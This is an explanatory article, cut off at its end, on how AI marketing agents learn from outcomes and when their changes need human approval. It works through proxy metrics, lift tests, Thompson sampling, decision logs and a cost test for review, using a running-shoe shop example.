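# Learning loops for AI marketing agents: which changes agents may make alone and which need human approval

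## What a marketing learning loop is and where people enter it

A marketing learning loop is a cycle in which a software agent reads data about a company's marketing, decides on a change, makes it, records what followed and uses that record in its next decision. Companies use these loops to choose messages, write advertisements, set bids for advertising space and move budgets. A mistake can cost a little or a great deal depending on the change, so a company has to decide which changes the agent may make alone and which need a person's approval.

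Suppose an online running-shoe shop spends $600 a day on two advertisements, split equally. Over the past fortnight, the cost per sale from advertisement A has risen from $20 to $30, while advertisement B's has stayed at $20. The shop now makes 25 sales a day, ten from A and fifteen from B. Its agent notices the rise and moves $150 a day from A to B. It records the data it used, the alternatives it considered (making no change or rewriting A) and the result it expects, which is 27 or 28 sales a day. A week later, it checks and finds that the shop is making 23. The extra spending on B has mostly reached people who are less likely to buy, so each sale from B now costs $25.

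The costs and sales figures in this example are signals, the data an agent reads before deciding. Stock levels or the weather could be signals too. Choosing to move the money is the decision, and changing the two budgets in the advertising account is the action. The outcome is the 23 sales a day. It is stored with the decision that came before it so that the agent can compare 23 with the 27 or 28 it expected and correct its estimate of B. The full entry, including who approved the change if anyone did, belongs in a decision log.

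Researchers have built agents that work this way. *HOBA* (2026), a paper on an agent for advertising auctions, sets out the cycle in pseudocode. A language model (a program trained on text that can read and write ordinary language) receives a written description of the campaign and a memory of earlier experience. It reasons about the situation, then produces new settings for the bidding software and a prediction of the outcome. When the results arrive, the model writes a reflection on its reasoning, its settings and how the results differed from its prediction, and adds this to its memory for the next round. Vendors describe the same cycle more loosely. Amazon Ads' *What is agentic AI?* lists the stages as perception, reasoning, execution and adaptation.

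The shop's agent waited a week because people often buy days after they click. BusySeed, an advertising agency, gives the example of a business whose customers take three days on average to buy. A manager there who reviews only the last three days will undercount sales, because some purchases have not come in yet, and may cut spending as a result. An agent that checks every hour can repeat this mistake many times in one morning.

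### The measures an agent learns from

Clicks are the easiest thing to count. Click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement appeared. In the example in Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, five clicks on 100 showings make a rate of 5%. PPC Land, a trade news site, traces the measure's popularity to a record that earlier media lacked. A web server logged the moment somebody clicked on a banner, whereas a television company could only estimate the audience for a commercial.

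A click by itself earns the shop nothing. A conversion is an action that the company values, and Google's *Conversion tracking* lists purchases, newsletter sign-ups, phone calls and downloads as examples. The average cost per conversion is the money spent divided by the number of conversions. In an example from Google's *Average CPA*, two conversions costing $2 and $4 have an average cost of $3. Marketers call this figure cost per sale when the conversion is a sale, and cost per lead when it is a lead, meaning a person who has shown interest and left contact details. The choice of measure matters in a learning loop because an agent rewarded for a low cost per lead may find people who fill in forms but never buy anything.

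Clicks and leads are proxy metrics, quick measures that stand in for something slower that matters more, such as profit. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what practitioners know about how far to trust such metrics, drawing on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Consistent with this, an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time.

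The exceptions they listed, though, were pricing, content quality, and getting more revenue from online game players, all of which are uncomfortably close to marketing. Facebook once switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An agent using only the first month's data would have rated clickbait as effective. The reassuring Netflix figure also comes from product changes on one large platform, and two months is a short time for a brand.

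Even a count of actual sales can mislead, because some buyers would have bought anyway. Someone who searches for a shop by name and clicks on its advertisement would probably have visited the shop without it. The incremental effect, or lift, of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To measure lift, a company withholds the advertisement from a randomly chosen holdout group and compares that group's purchases with those of the rest of the audience. Google's *About Conversion Lift* describes a tool for such comparisons. The tool also reports the incremental cost per action, which is total spending divided by the number of conversions the advertising caused.

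The two kinds of cost can differ widely. Suppose the shop splits its audience at random into equal halves and spends $3,000 advertising to one of them. That half makes 100 purchases, and the holdout half makes 80. Crediting the advertisement with all 100 gives a cost per sale of $30, but it caused only about 20 of them, so each extra sale cost $150. An agent that sees only the $30 figure will tend to increase spending. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* recommends waiting until such a study ends before relying on its results.

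The running-shoe example has the same problem. Sales fell from 25 a day to 23 after the agent moved the money, but a rival's discount or a week of rain could also have caused the drop. Only a comparison with similar customers still under the old budget split would separate the agent's effect from other causes. Without that comparison, the decision log may contain the wrong explanation for the drop, even if its sales figures are accurate.

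### What an agent can change

In older, rule-based automation, a person writes both the condition and the response. Google's *Set up automated rules* gives the example of raising a bid whenever an advertisement drops off the first page of search results. Learning systems replace many such rules with predictions, and set the bid for each showing of an advertisement by how likely it seems to lead to a sale. Language-model agents can also take a goal in ordinary words and work through several steps towards it. Spotify preferred them because its advertising logic changed so often that a fixed decision tree would have become brittle almost immediately, according to its article *Our Multi-Agent Architecture for Smarter Advertising*.

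*Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) identifies delegation as the constant: the marketer sets an objective, a budget and some constraints, and the software decides the specifics within them. How much the software can decide depends on its action space, the full set of changes it can make. That space has grown quickly. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) lists official connections for outside AI agents at Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X, though the agents' ability to read and change data varies greatly between them. These connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to other software.

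Meta first let outside AI systems create and edit whole campaigns in advertisers' accounts on April 29, 2026, PPC Land reported. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, a connected agent can also set up lift studies and A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of people, and read the account's log of changes. An agent with that access can read signals, act and measure outcomes through a single connection.

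The table below sorts the changes a marketing agent might make, from quick and small to slow and large. The times are rough and vary by business.

| Type of change | Example for the shoe shop | When the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | Offer $1.10 for a click instead of $1.00 | Hours to days |
| Send times | Email customers at seven in the evening instead of nine in the morning | Days |
| Choice among approved messages | Show one approved headline more often than another | Days to weeks |
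| New text | Write a headline that nobody at the shop has read | Days to weeks |
| New audiences | Advertise to hikers as well as runners | Weeks |
| Budget moves between channels | Shift money from search advertising to video | Weeks to months |
| Prices | Cut a shoe from $90 to $80 | Days for sales, months for what customers come to expect |
| Product claims | State that the shoe prevents knee injuries | Days for sales, much longer for complaints and legal trouble |
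| Brand position | Present the shop as a discounter instead of a specialist | Months to years |

Software has been making the changes near the top for some time. Google's automated bidding uses more than 20 signals at the moment of each auction, Rijo notes, and customer databases already set the times at which emails are sent. Software is now starting to write new text too. Google's system for generating advertising copy refreshes its material at least every 48 hours, and runs a generated version only when it predicts that version will outperform the advertiser's own. Agents built for other tasks can also change prices. In *AI agents in marketing*, an article for IBM, Finio and Downie imagine an agent that recognises from a shopper's questions that a purchase is likely and offers a discount. A company might classify that agent as customer service, although it is making a pricing decision.

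Much of what an agent does is incremental optimisation: small changes within a goal, a budget and a set of options that people have already fixed. A strategic decision sets or alters the goal, the audience, the brand's claims, the price policy or the total budget. It is tempting to draw the line by the amount of money involved, and that does not work. Suppose the agent moves $40,000 over a season from one approved advertisement to another. The sum is large for a shoe shop, yet people had already settled the total budget, the goal and the wording of both advertisements, so the move is still optimisation. Now suppose it adds the words "prevents knee injuries" to a headline. The edit costs nothing and may well raise the click-through rate. It also commits the shop to a medical claim that nobody there has checked, and that makes it strategic. (Whether a change ought to need approval depends on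 further things, such as the cost of a mistake and of the reviewer's time.)

Small changes can also add up. An agent that raises a bid by 5% a day turns $1.00 into $4.32 in 30 days, though no single change looks alarming. Google's *Tips for using automated rules* recommends setting a minimum and a maximum for bids and budgets, because continuous increases can make clicks needlessly expensive. A limit like this, enforced outside the agent, is a guardrail. Cumulative drift, in which many permitted changes add up to a large one that nobody approved, is harder to catch when it isn't tied to a single number. For example, existing customers are usually cheaper to sell to than new ones. If the shop's agent shifts one percentage point of the budget towards them each day, starting from an even split, then after 50 days the shop has stopped looking for new customers, even if every bid stayed under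 its maximum.

### Where a person can stand

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that designers choose how much an agent does alone, and that this does not follow automatically from how capable the agent is. It describes five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. In a marketing loop that mostly runs by itself, people are likely to enter at four points.

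In one position, people give advice only when the agent asks for it. The agent plans and acts, and consults a person when it needs knowledge or a preference missing from its data. Before moving money away from advertisement A, the shop's agent might have asked whether anything had changed, and learned that the shoe was out of stock in the most popular sizes. This position takes little of people's time, but it relies on the agent to recognise when it is missing something. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list when the agent should consult people as an open design question.

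A person can also learn of changes afterwards. Google automatically applies some of its own recommendations to an advertiser's account, and Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations* explains how to track them through a history tab and optional weekly emails. Checking afterwards suits changes that are easy to undo. The advertiser can switch the feature off but cannot recover money already spent, and an advertiser who relies on the weekly email may not learn of a change until after several days of spending.

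People can enter the loop before the agent acts, through an approval gate that stops the system from carrying out a change until an authorised person accepts it. Google introduced Ads Advisor, its language-model agent for advertisers, with this kind of gate. The agent suggests changes and applies them "with your review and approval" (Taylor, 2025, *Google's AI advisors*). For a similar tool, Ask Advisor, Google makes users responsible for checking that the suggestions they accept are accurate. Checking takes more work than clicking a button, and people may not keep it up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" once users stop paying attention.

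People in the industry disagree about how much human approval is enough. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, a large media-buying company, said on a panel in 2026 that humans should be in the loop for every task. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, took her to be sincere but asked whether the software was bound by the same principle. The question is fair, because a policy that a human approves everything doesn't stop an agent whose login lets it change the budget. Amazon Ads, which sells such agents, says they should not have to wait for approval of every tactical decision, though oversight remains for "critical decisions". How much oversight that means depends on who decides what is critical, which Amazon Ads does not specify in its guide.

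In the remaining position, a person sets the agent's options in advance. They might approve 20 headlines for the agent to choose from, or set a range for bids. When Google introduced automatic recommendations, it let advertisers choose which of more than 17 types Google could apply, according to its *Optimize your campaigns more efficiently*. The person does most of the work before the loop starts, and the agent can then act at full speed within those limits. The person still needs to revisit the list, because a headline that was true in March may be false by June if the shoe has a new sole.

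A company can use several of these positions at once. Google's automatic recommendations, for example, combine a choice made in advance with a report afterwards. The shoe shop might set a bid ceiling and a list of approved headlines, read a weekly summary of how the agent moved budget between advertisements, and have the agent ask about stock whenever sales drop suddenly. Someone would also review any new claim about how the shoes affect people's knees before it was published.

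## Theory of the loop: how an agent learns from outcomes

To improve with practice, an agent has to turn each recorded outcome into a number and use that number to adjust its next choice. In *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences*, Abboud, Hanna and colleagues (2025) set out a full method for doing this with marketing messages. They work at Aampe, which makes such agents. Their method decides which emails, phone notifications and in-app messages each customer of an app receives, and it covered 150 million users at publication.

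### Scoring a message

The method first splits a message into parts. Suppose the shoe shop has five tones of voice, six offers, four greetings, seven sending times and three channels. That makes 2,520 combinations, too many to try on each customer. The agent instead picks one item from each list, so it has only 25 items to learn about. The system then searches the shop's catalogue for the message that best matches the combination and sends it. Marketing staff write the lists and keep them up to date, so the agent can send only offers that staff have written. Because it learns about each item separately, the agent may miss how parts work together, such as when a joke might help a discount email but ruin one about a late delivery.

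Next, the agent needs to measure how a customer responded. Purchases are rare, so it also counts events that tend to come before them, such as opening the app. Each event *e* gets a weight according to how well it predicts the goal:

w(e) = ln [ P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal) ]

The fraction divides the probability of the event when the goal follows by its probability when the goal does not. If customers put a shoe in their basket in 40% of the periods that lead to a purchase and in 4% of those that don't, the event's weight is ln(10), or about 2.30. If they open the app in 90% of the periods that lead to a purchase and in 60% of those that don't, the weight is only ln(1.5), or about 0.41. An event that is more common in periods that don't lead to a purchase gets a negative weight.

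A customer's score over a period adds up these weights, each multiplied by a second weight for time:

Y = Σ w(e) × w(t)

The time weight halves at a regular interval, which the company sets. With a half-life of one day, an event two days from the message counts a quarter as much as an event at nearly the same time as the message.

To allow for customers who would have bought anyway, Abboud and colleagues use a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in one customer's score with the change among similar customers who got no message:

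ΔY = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the score of the customer who received the message, and C is the score of the comparison customers. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark periods of equal length before and after the message. If the customer's score rises from 0.2 to 1.6 while the comparison customers' score rises from 0.3 to 0.8 because it is payday, the message gets credit for 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

The method compares each customer with a group of similar customers. Using only the most similar one would give a close match but a noisy comparison, because one person's week can be unusual. Averaging over everyone would reduce the noise but include people who behave differently. The method still has to assume that, without the message, the customer's score would have changed as the group's did, and the data can't prove this.

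### Choosing the next message

The agent has to decide how much to trust its results. If it always sends the message with the best record so far, it can permanently drop a good message because of poor early results. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by sending each message about as often as it is likely to be the best.

Abboud and colleagues first reduce each estimated effect to a success or a failure. This makes the system easier to interpret, but a customer who buys three pairs of shoes counts the same as one who buys a single pair. The agent represents its belief about a message's success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Russo, Van Roy and colleagues update this belief by adding one to the first number after a success and one to the second after a failure. Beta(1,1)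 is a common starting point because it makes every rate equally plausible.

Suppose the shop has sent a discount message and a shoe-fitting guide to ten customers each. The discount had four successes and six failures, which makes its curve Beta(5,7), with an average of 5/12, or 42%. The guide had two successes and eight failures, which makes its curve Beta(3,9), with an average of 25%. The agent draws one random rate from each curve, say 0.36 for the discount and 0.29 for the guide, and sends the discount because its rate is higher. Over many draws, the discount would have the higher rate about 82% of the time.

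This customer doesn't respond. The discount's curve becomes Beta(5,8), its average drops to 38%, and its chance of winning the next draw falls to 78%. A success would have made the curve Beta(6,7) and raised the chance to 88%. The guide's curve doesn't change, because the agent learned nothing about the guide.

Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with simpler rules. In their example, an agent has tried two options a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third option five times, with two successes. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest success rate so far will probably never try the third again. An agent that experiments at random will try the second option, which is almost certainly worse than the first, as often as the third, which might be better. Thompson sampling chooses the first option about 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second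 almost never.

A new customer has no record, so Abboud and colleagues start the curve from the behaviour of similar customers, then adjust it using the customer's own responses.

### What a loop can learn quickly

The agent in the example began to favour the discount after twenty emails, which are too few to show that discounts work better. The agent can act on such thin evidence because a wrong guess between two approved messages does little harm and the next results will help correct it. Someone using the agent's records to rewrite the shop's strategy around discounts needs much stronger evidence.

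How much stronger is a matter of arithmetic. To compare two versions of something on randomly chosen groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* the difference to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If 2% of visitors buy and the shop hopes to detect a 10% relative rise, to 2.2%, then p is 0.02 and d is 0.002. The answer is 78,400 people per group. At 2%, the shop's 25 sales a day imply 1,250 visitors, or 625 for each version, so the test would last four months.

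| What the shop wants to detect | People per group | Days at 625 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase rate up from 2% to 3% | 3,136 | 5 |
| Email opening rate up from 20% to 22% | 6,400 | 10 |
| Purchase rate up from 2% to 2.2% | 78,400 | 125 |
| Purchase rate up from 2% to 2.1% | 313,600 | 502 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A loop can therefore find large improvements within days, while small ones may take longer to find than the season in which they matter. Opening an email is common, so agents can learn about open rates quickly, which is partly why they end up relying on them.

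Effects on sales revenue are even harder to measure. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments by large American retailers and financial firms that had spent a total of $2.8 million on display advertising. In their typical retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents a person and had to raise sales by 35 cents a person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 a person, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. With 35 cents as the effect and the square of $75 in place of p(1 − p), the formula gives about 735,000 people per group just to show that a campaign with this 25% return had any effect.

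Measuring whether a campaign was worth its cost takes even more data. Only three of the 25 experiments could have reliably distinguished a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where advertising can change sales by a larger proportion. For a large retailer, though, an agent's estimate of last week's return on advertising to the nearest percentage point is mostly noise.

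In Lewis and Rao's figures, a campaign with a 25% return explained about five millionths of the variation in sales between people, so a very slight mismatch between customers who saw an advertisement and those who didn't can hide the true effect. They list difference-in-differences among the methods vulnerable to this error. Display advertisements are cheap and weak, but a phone notification has a much more visible effect on whether someone opens an app. Abboud and colleagues' scoring method is therefore most at risk when it estimates effects on purchases. A random holdout group for the whole system can show whether the agent's scores correspond to real gains, even when no single score is reliable.

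Late purchases cause a different kind of error. Suppose 3% of people who get the discount buy within two days and nobody buys later, while 2% of those who get the fitting guide buy within two days and another 2% buy over the following fortnight. An agent that counts only purchases made within two days will learn to prefer the discount, however many emails it sends. Waiting the extra fortnight fixes this but slows learning. By then the customer may also have received four more messages, any of which could have prompted the purchase.

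Tastes also change, but the simple version of Thompson sampling assumes they stay the same. Imagine a message about grip on ice that has earned 400 purchases from 10,000 sends, a rate of 4%. In spring, its true rate drops to 1%. The shop would have to send it another 5,000 times before its average fell to 3%, because the winter's evidence still counts in full. To adapt faster, the agent can learn only from recent results. *HOBA*, the auction-bidding system from the previous section, checks whether recent rewards look different from earlier ones and temporarily doubles its exploration when they do. Both remedies leave the agent with less evidence, so it can't be as sure of its choices as in a stable market.

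Abboud and colleagues sensibly weight each proxy event by how well it predicts the goal, to keep clicks and app openings in proportion. But the score adds these weights together, and six app openings at 0.41 each outscore a basket addition at 2.30. A message that makes people check the app repeatedly can therefore beat one that gets them to add a product to their basket. The weights also come from past behaviour, so if the agent gets people to open the app out of curiosity, openings will predict purchases less well and the weights will need recalculating. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a trial of this approach in which days with app openings from notifications rose by 65% and days with conversions rose by 0.3%.

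### When each advertisement reaches different people

A company chooses who gets each of its own emails, but on an advertising platform such as Facebook or Google, the platform's software makes much of the decision about who sees each advertisement. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how this can distort a test of two advertisements. In their example, a landscaper tests one advertisement that presents the business as attractive and another that presents it as environmentally friendly. The platform splits the audience at random, but within each half it shows the advertisement to the people its software predicts will respond. The environmental advertisement goes largely to nature lovers, and the other goes largely to people interested in crafts and decoration. If the environmental one gets more enquiries, its wording may be better, or nature lovers may be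 more interested in this landscaper whatever the wording. An advertisement can even get the better results while working less well on every kind of person, if the platform shows it to people who are more likely to respond to either advertisement.

Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery, and they found it in a recruitment test for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, though the city had specified the same audience for both. The gap is small, but sex was one of the few characteristics the researchers could see. The platform chooses who sees each ad using far more information than it reports, so an advertiser can't correct for differences in the unreported characteristics.

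Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) had access to that information because four of the five work for Meta, one of them part-time. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* compares the groups in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics and reports a meaningful difference in 22% of the comparisons. In 3,204 lift tests, which use a holdout group, the figure was 0.16%. A lift test therefore reliably measures one advertisement's effect on the people the platform chose for it. But Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the lift of two advertisements has the same problem as an A/B test, because each lift is measured on a different group of people.

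The two teams disagree about whether an advertiser can avoid this problem. Braun and Schwartz think the platforms' tools make it impossible to isolate the effect of the wording. Burtch and colleagues detected no imbalance when both advertisements had identical goals, targeting, budgets, bids and placements, but only 20 of the advertisers' tests they could find met those conditions. They also argue that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful, since it shows how each advertisement would perform in normal use.

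For a learning loop, I would put the weight on what happens to the result afterwards.

If the agent only has to choose which of two advertisements to keep running on the same platform, it needs the mixed result. But if it stores the lesson that customers prefer green wording and applies it to emails or packaging, it may be spreading a false conclusion.

### Fast loops inside slow ones

Some decisions recur thousands of times a second and others once a quarter, so one loop can't handle them all. Engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou built *HOBA*, which nests three loops that run at different speeds. In the fastest, bidding programs set a price for each auction within milliseconds. Every two minutes, a second loop chooses which of five to ten such programs to use, based on a running estimate of how well each performs in current conditions. Once an hour, a language model reviews the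 campaign and sets limits for the other two loops, including the lowest and highest bids and the pace of spending.

The language model sets limits on bids but never the bids themselves, and engineers fixed the permitted range of its settings in advance. Bid limits must lie between 0.1 and 3 times the advertiser's target cost per sale, and the pace of spending between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Ordinary software moves any value outside its range to the nearest permitted one. If the model's output is malformed or breaks a rule, the system queries it again up to three times, then returns to the last valid settings if those attempts fail.

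Each bid then passes through two more limits. Say the shoe shop's target is $20 a sale and the language model has set this hour's bid range at 0.5 to 1.2 times the target, or $10 to $24. The last bid was $15, and bids may move by at most 20% at a time. If a bidding program now proposes $30, the first limit cuts the bid to $24 and the second cuts it to $18.

The order of the two limits matters. Suppose the language model then detects a problem and lowers the ceiling to $12. The first limit cuts the next bid to $12, but the second allows a fall of only 20% from $18, so it raises the bid to $14.40. The bid stays above the new ceiling for one more step. *HOBA* describes the arrangement as guaranteeing that every bid respects the bounds, but under its formula a sudden tightening takes effect gradually. A company that wants a new ceiling to take effect immediately should apply the ceiling last.

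In simulated auctions, *HOBA*'s score fell by 7.1% without the language model, by 4.8% with a small trained network in its place, and by 10.7% without the two-minute loop. Choosing well among tested bidding programs therefore helps more than the language model does. Reviewing the bounds every four hours instead of every hour lowered the score by 3.8%, while reviewing them every half hour raised it by 1.2% at twice the price. In a week-long test on 4,982 live campaigns, the share of campaigns that stayed within their target cost, weighted by spending, rose from 90.0% to 93.2%.

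The system did worse than its predecessor on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, where it had too little data to learn from, and it handed these back to a more cautious program. The shoe shop's 25 sales a day would be enough for one campaign, but if it divided them among fifteen, most would get fewer than three a day.

In *LBM*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently. A large language model reasons ahead of time about whether to bid higher or lower, and a smaller model turns that reasoning into exact adjustments to the bidding formula. They separate the two because competing bids can be very close and language models handle precise numbers poorly. The platforms they describe typically adjust the formula about every 30 minutes, which leaves time for the slower model to run. In *LBM*, a model built from a language model helps determine the bid, so its errors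 can affect the auction more directly than in *HOBA*.

### The decision log

The table shows what a decision log could hold, using the discount email from earlier.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Decision 4817, 3 March, 09:00 | Ties the outcome to this decision |
| Versions | Model, instructions and software in use | Shows whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
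| Signals | Past customer; opened two of the last five emails; size in stock at 08:55 | Shows what the agent knew at the time |
| Options | Discount message, fitting guide | Shows what else the agent could have done |
| Beliefs | Beta(5,7) and Beta(3,9) | Allows someone to recalculate the choice |
| Choice | Discount message | |
| Probability of that choice | 0.82 | Allows estimates for other policies |
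| Expected outcome and deadline | 42% chance of success by 10 March | Gives the result something to be compared with |
| Limits in force | At most three messages a week and 10% off | Shows whether a guardrail shaped the choice |
| Approval | The marketing manager approved the wording on 20 February | Shows who is responsible |
| Action carried out | Email delivered at 18:02 | Catches differences between the choice and the action |
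| Outcome and comparison | No purchase by 10 March; similar customers' scores rose by 0.5 | Feeds the next decision |

The agent should fill in every field up to and including the approval before it acts. An explanation written after the results arrive may fit those results better than it reflects why the agent made the decision.

The probability is the field that teams are most likely to leave out, partly because Thompson sampling doesn't produce it. The agent draws random rates and takes the highest, and at no point does it calculate that the discount had an 82% chance. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, derives the missing figure. For message 1 among several it is

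π(1) = ∫ f₁(r) × F₂(r) × F₃(r) × … dr

Here f₁(r) is how plausible the rate *r* is for message 1, and each F(r) is the chance that another message's draw falls below *r*. The integral adds up all the ways message 1 could win. A small shop can get nearly the same answer by repeating the draw 10,000 times and counting how often message 1 wins, although Jeunen considers that too much computation for most large systems.

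When the agent assembles a message from parts, the log should record both the parts it picked and the message it sent. Several combinations of parts may produce the same message in the catalogue, in which case the probability of sending that message is the sum of those combinations' probabilities.

On an advertising platform, the probability may not exist in usable form. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, explains that an ad reaches a person through a chain of ranking models, auctions, filters and business rules, and that platforms typically don't log the overall probability. A company can still record the probability with which its own agent chose a budget or a headline, but not the probability that a given person would see the resulting ad.

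Language-model agents have a similar gap. When a model writes "move $150 to B", it doesn't provide a reliable probability that it would have written something else. One workaround is to have the model propose a few acceptable options, then have ordinary software pick one at random and record the probability it assigned to each.

### Estimating what another policy would have earned

With those probabilities, a team can use old decisions to estimate how a different policy would have done, without running it. A policy here means a rule for choosing actions. The technique is inverse-propensity estimation, "propensity" being another word for the probability of a choice. *Breaking Determinism* (2025), a paper on advertising auctions, gives the formula:

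V = (1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

For each of *n* decisions, *r* is the result, *a* the action and *x* what the agent knew. The fraction is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. A result therefore counts for more when it came from an action that the old policy rarely took and the new one often would.

Suppose the shop's agent has sent 1,000 emails, half to past customers and half to newcomers. It chose the discount with probability 0.8 for past customers and 0.2 for newcomers.

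| Group and message | Probability | Emails | Purchases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past customers, discount | 0.8 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Past customers, guide | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Newcomers, discount | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Newcomers, guide | 0.8 | 400 | 16 | 4% |

Overall, the 500 discount emails led to 42 purchases (8.4%), and the 500 guide emails led to 28 (5.6%). The discount looks better only because the agent sent it mostly to past customers, who buy more whichever email they receive.

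In the estimate for sending everybody the guide, the 12 purchases by past customers each count 1/0.2 = 5 times, because the old policy sent those customers the guide only a fifth of the time. The 16 purchases by newcomers each count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The total is 60 + 20 = 80 purchases per 1,000 emails, or 8%. The same calculation for sending everybody the discount gives 40 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 60, or 6%. The agent's actual policy earned 70 purchases, or 7%, so the shop would have done better with the guide alone. An advertiser facing divergent delivery has data mixed in the same way, but can't do this calculation because the platform doesn't share the probabilities.

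The 8% estimate is less reliable than it looks because three-quarters of it comes from 12 purchases. If there had been nine, the estimate would have been 6.5%. Malmir and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the guide-only policy, it is 320, so the 1,000 emails provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones.

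The method fails if the old policy never took the action in question. If the agent had always sent past customers the discount, its log would contain no data on how they respond to the guide, and no weighting could make up for that. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that standard estimators are severely biased when the data come from a policy with no randomness. Thompson sampling helps because it keeps trying options that might still be best. A team that expects to need such estimates can also set a minimum probability for each option, as long as it is willing to send any of them.

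An agent can sometimes learn more from a test period by tailoring its choices to the question than by spreading them evenly. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), 1,000 observations from a tailored policy were as informative as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random.

When the probabilities are missing, a team can train a model to predict results and apply it to the choices a new policy would make. *HOBA* combines this with probabilities it estimates from the previous week's data. Such a model has little data to learn from when the new policy makes choices the old one seldom made, and Malmir and colleagues recommend a live experiment for those cases. The same applies to a headline nobody has sent or a price the shop has never charged.

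## Theory of the boundary: when a person should approve a change

When the shoe shop's agent writes a new headline, someone has to decide whether the agent may publish it and see how customers respond or a person should review it first. Review takes time and delays good headlines as well as bad ones. An approval gate is therefore worth having only where it prevents more harm than the review and delay cause, and a company can write that comparison as a formula.

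### The expected-loss test

Suppose a proposed change has a probability *p* of being harmful. A harmful change costs *L* dollars a day for the *d* days until someone reverses it, plus *R* dollars that reversing it can't recover. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × (L × d + R). A reviewer who catches a share *q* of harmful changes prevents that share of the loss.

Against this, the reviewer's time costs *c*, and the company forgoes an expected gain *w* while the change waits. Reviewers also refuse some good changes. If they refuse a share *f* of them and a good change is worth *G*, those refusals have an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × G. Review pays when

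p × q × (L × d + R) > c + w + (1 − p) × f × G

The table applies this, with invented figures, to two changes the shop's agent might propose. One replaces a headline with one that makes no new claim about the shoe. The other adds the words "prevents knee injuries".

| Quantity | Headline swap | Knee claim |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of harm | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| q, share of harmful changes caught | 0.4 | 0.8 |
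| L, daily loss | $15 | $20 |
| d, days until reversal | 4 | 30 |
| R, loss that reversal can't undo | $0 | $40,000 |
| c, cost of review | $10 | $300 |
| w, expected gain lost by waiting | $7 | $120 |
| f, share of good changes refused | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| G, value of a good change | $200 | $3,000 |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **$7.20** | **$6,496** |
| **Expected cost of review** | **$31** | **$1,140** |

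A bad headline costs the shop $15 a day until the agent notices and switches back. Human review would prevent $7.20 of expected loss but cost $31, so the agent should make the change without approval. Even a reviewer who caught every bad headline and refused no good ones would leave the shop only $1 better off, saving $18 for $17 of time and delay.

The knee claim's daily loss is also small, a few refunds to disappointed customers. Without R, review would prevent only $96 of expected loss and wouldn't be worth paying for. The $40,000 represents legal costs and the loss of customers who stop trusting the shop, and removing the claim after a month recovers none of it.

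The test treats each change separately, but in a learning loop one bad decision can feed the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to a simpler model, in which review catches everything. If *u* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one such action and β the rate at which errors spread, the cost per action is

(1 − u) × c + u × h × (1 + βu)

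When errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review everything if h is larger than c and nothing if it is smaller. When errors do spread and h is smaller than c, the cheapest policy can be to leave a share u = (c − h) / (2βh) of actions unreviewed and review the rest. In the paper's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That implies a β of about 1.28, at which reviewing a fifth saves less than 3% compared with reviewing nothing. A better reason to review a sample of low-harm changes is to estimate p.

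### When to pass a decision to a person

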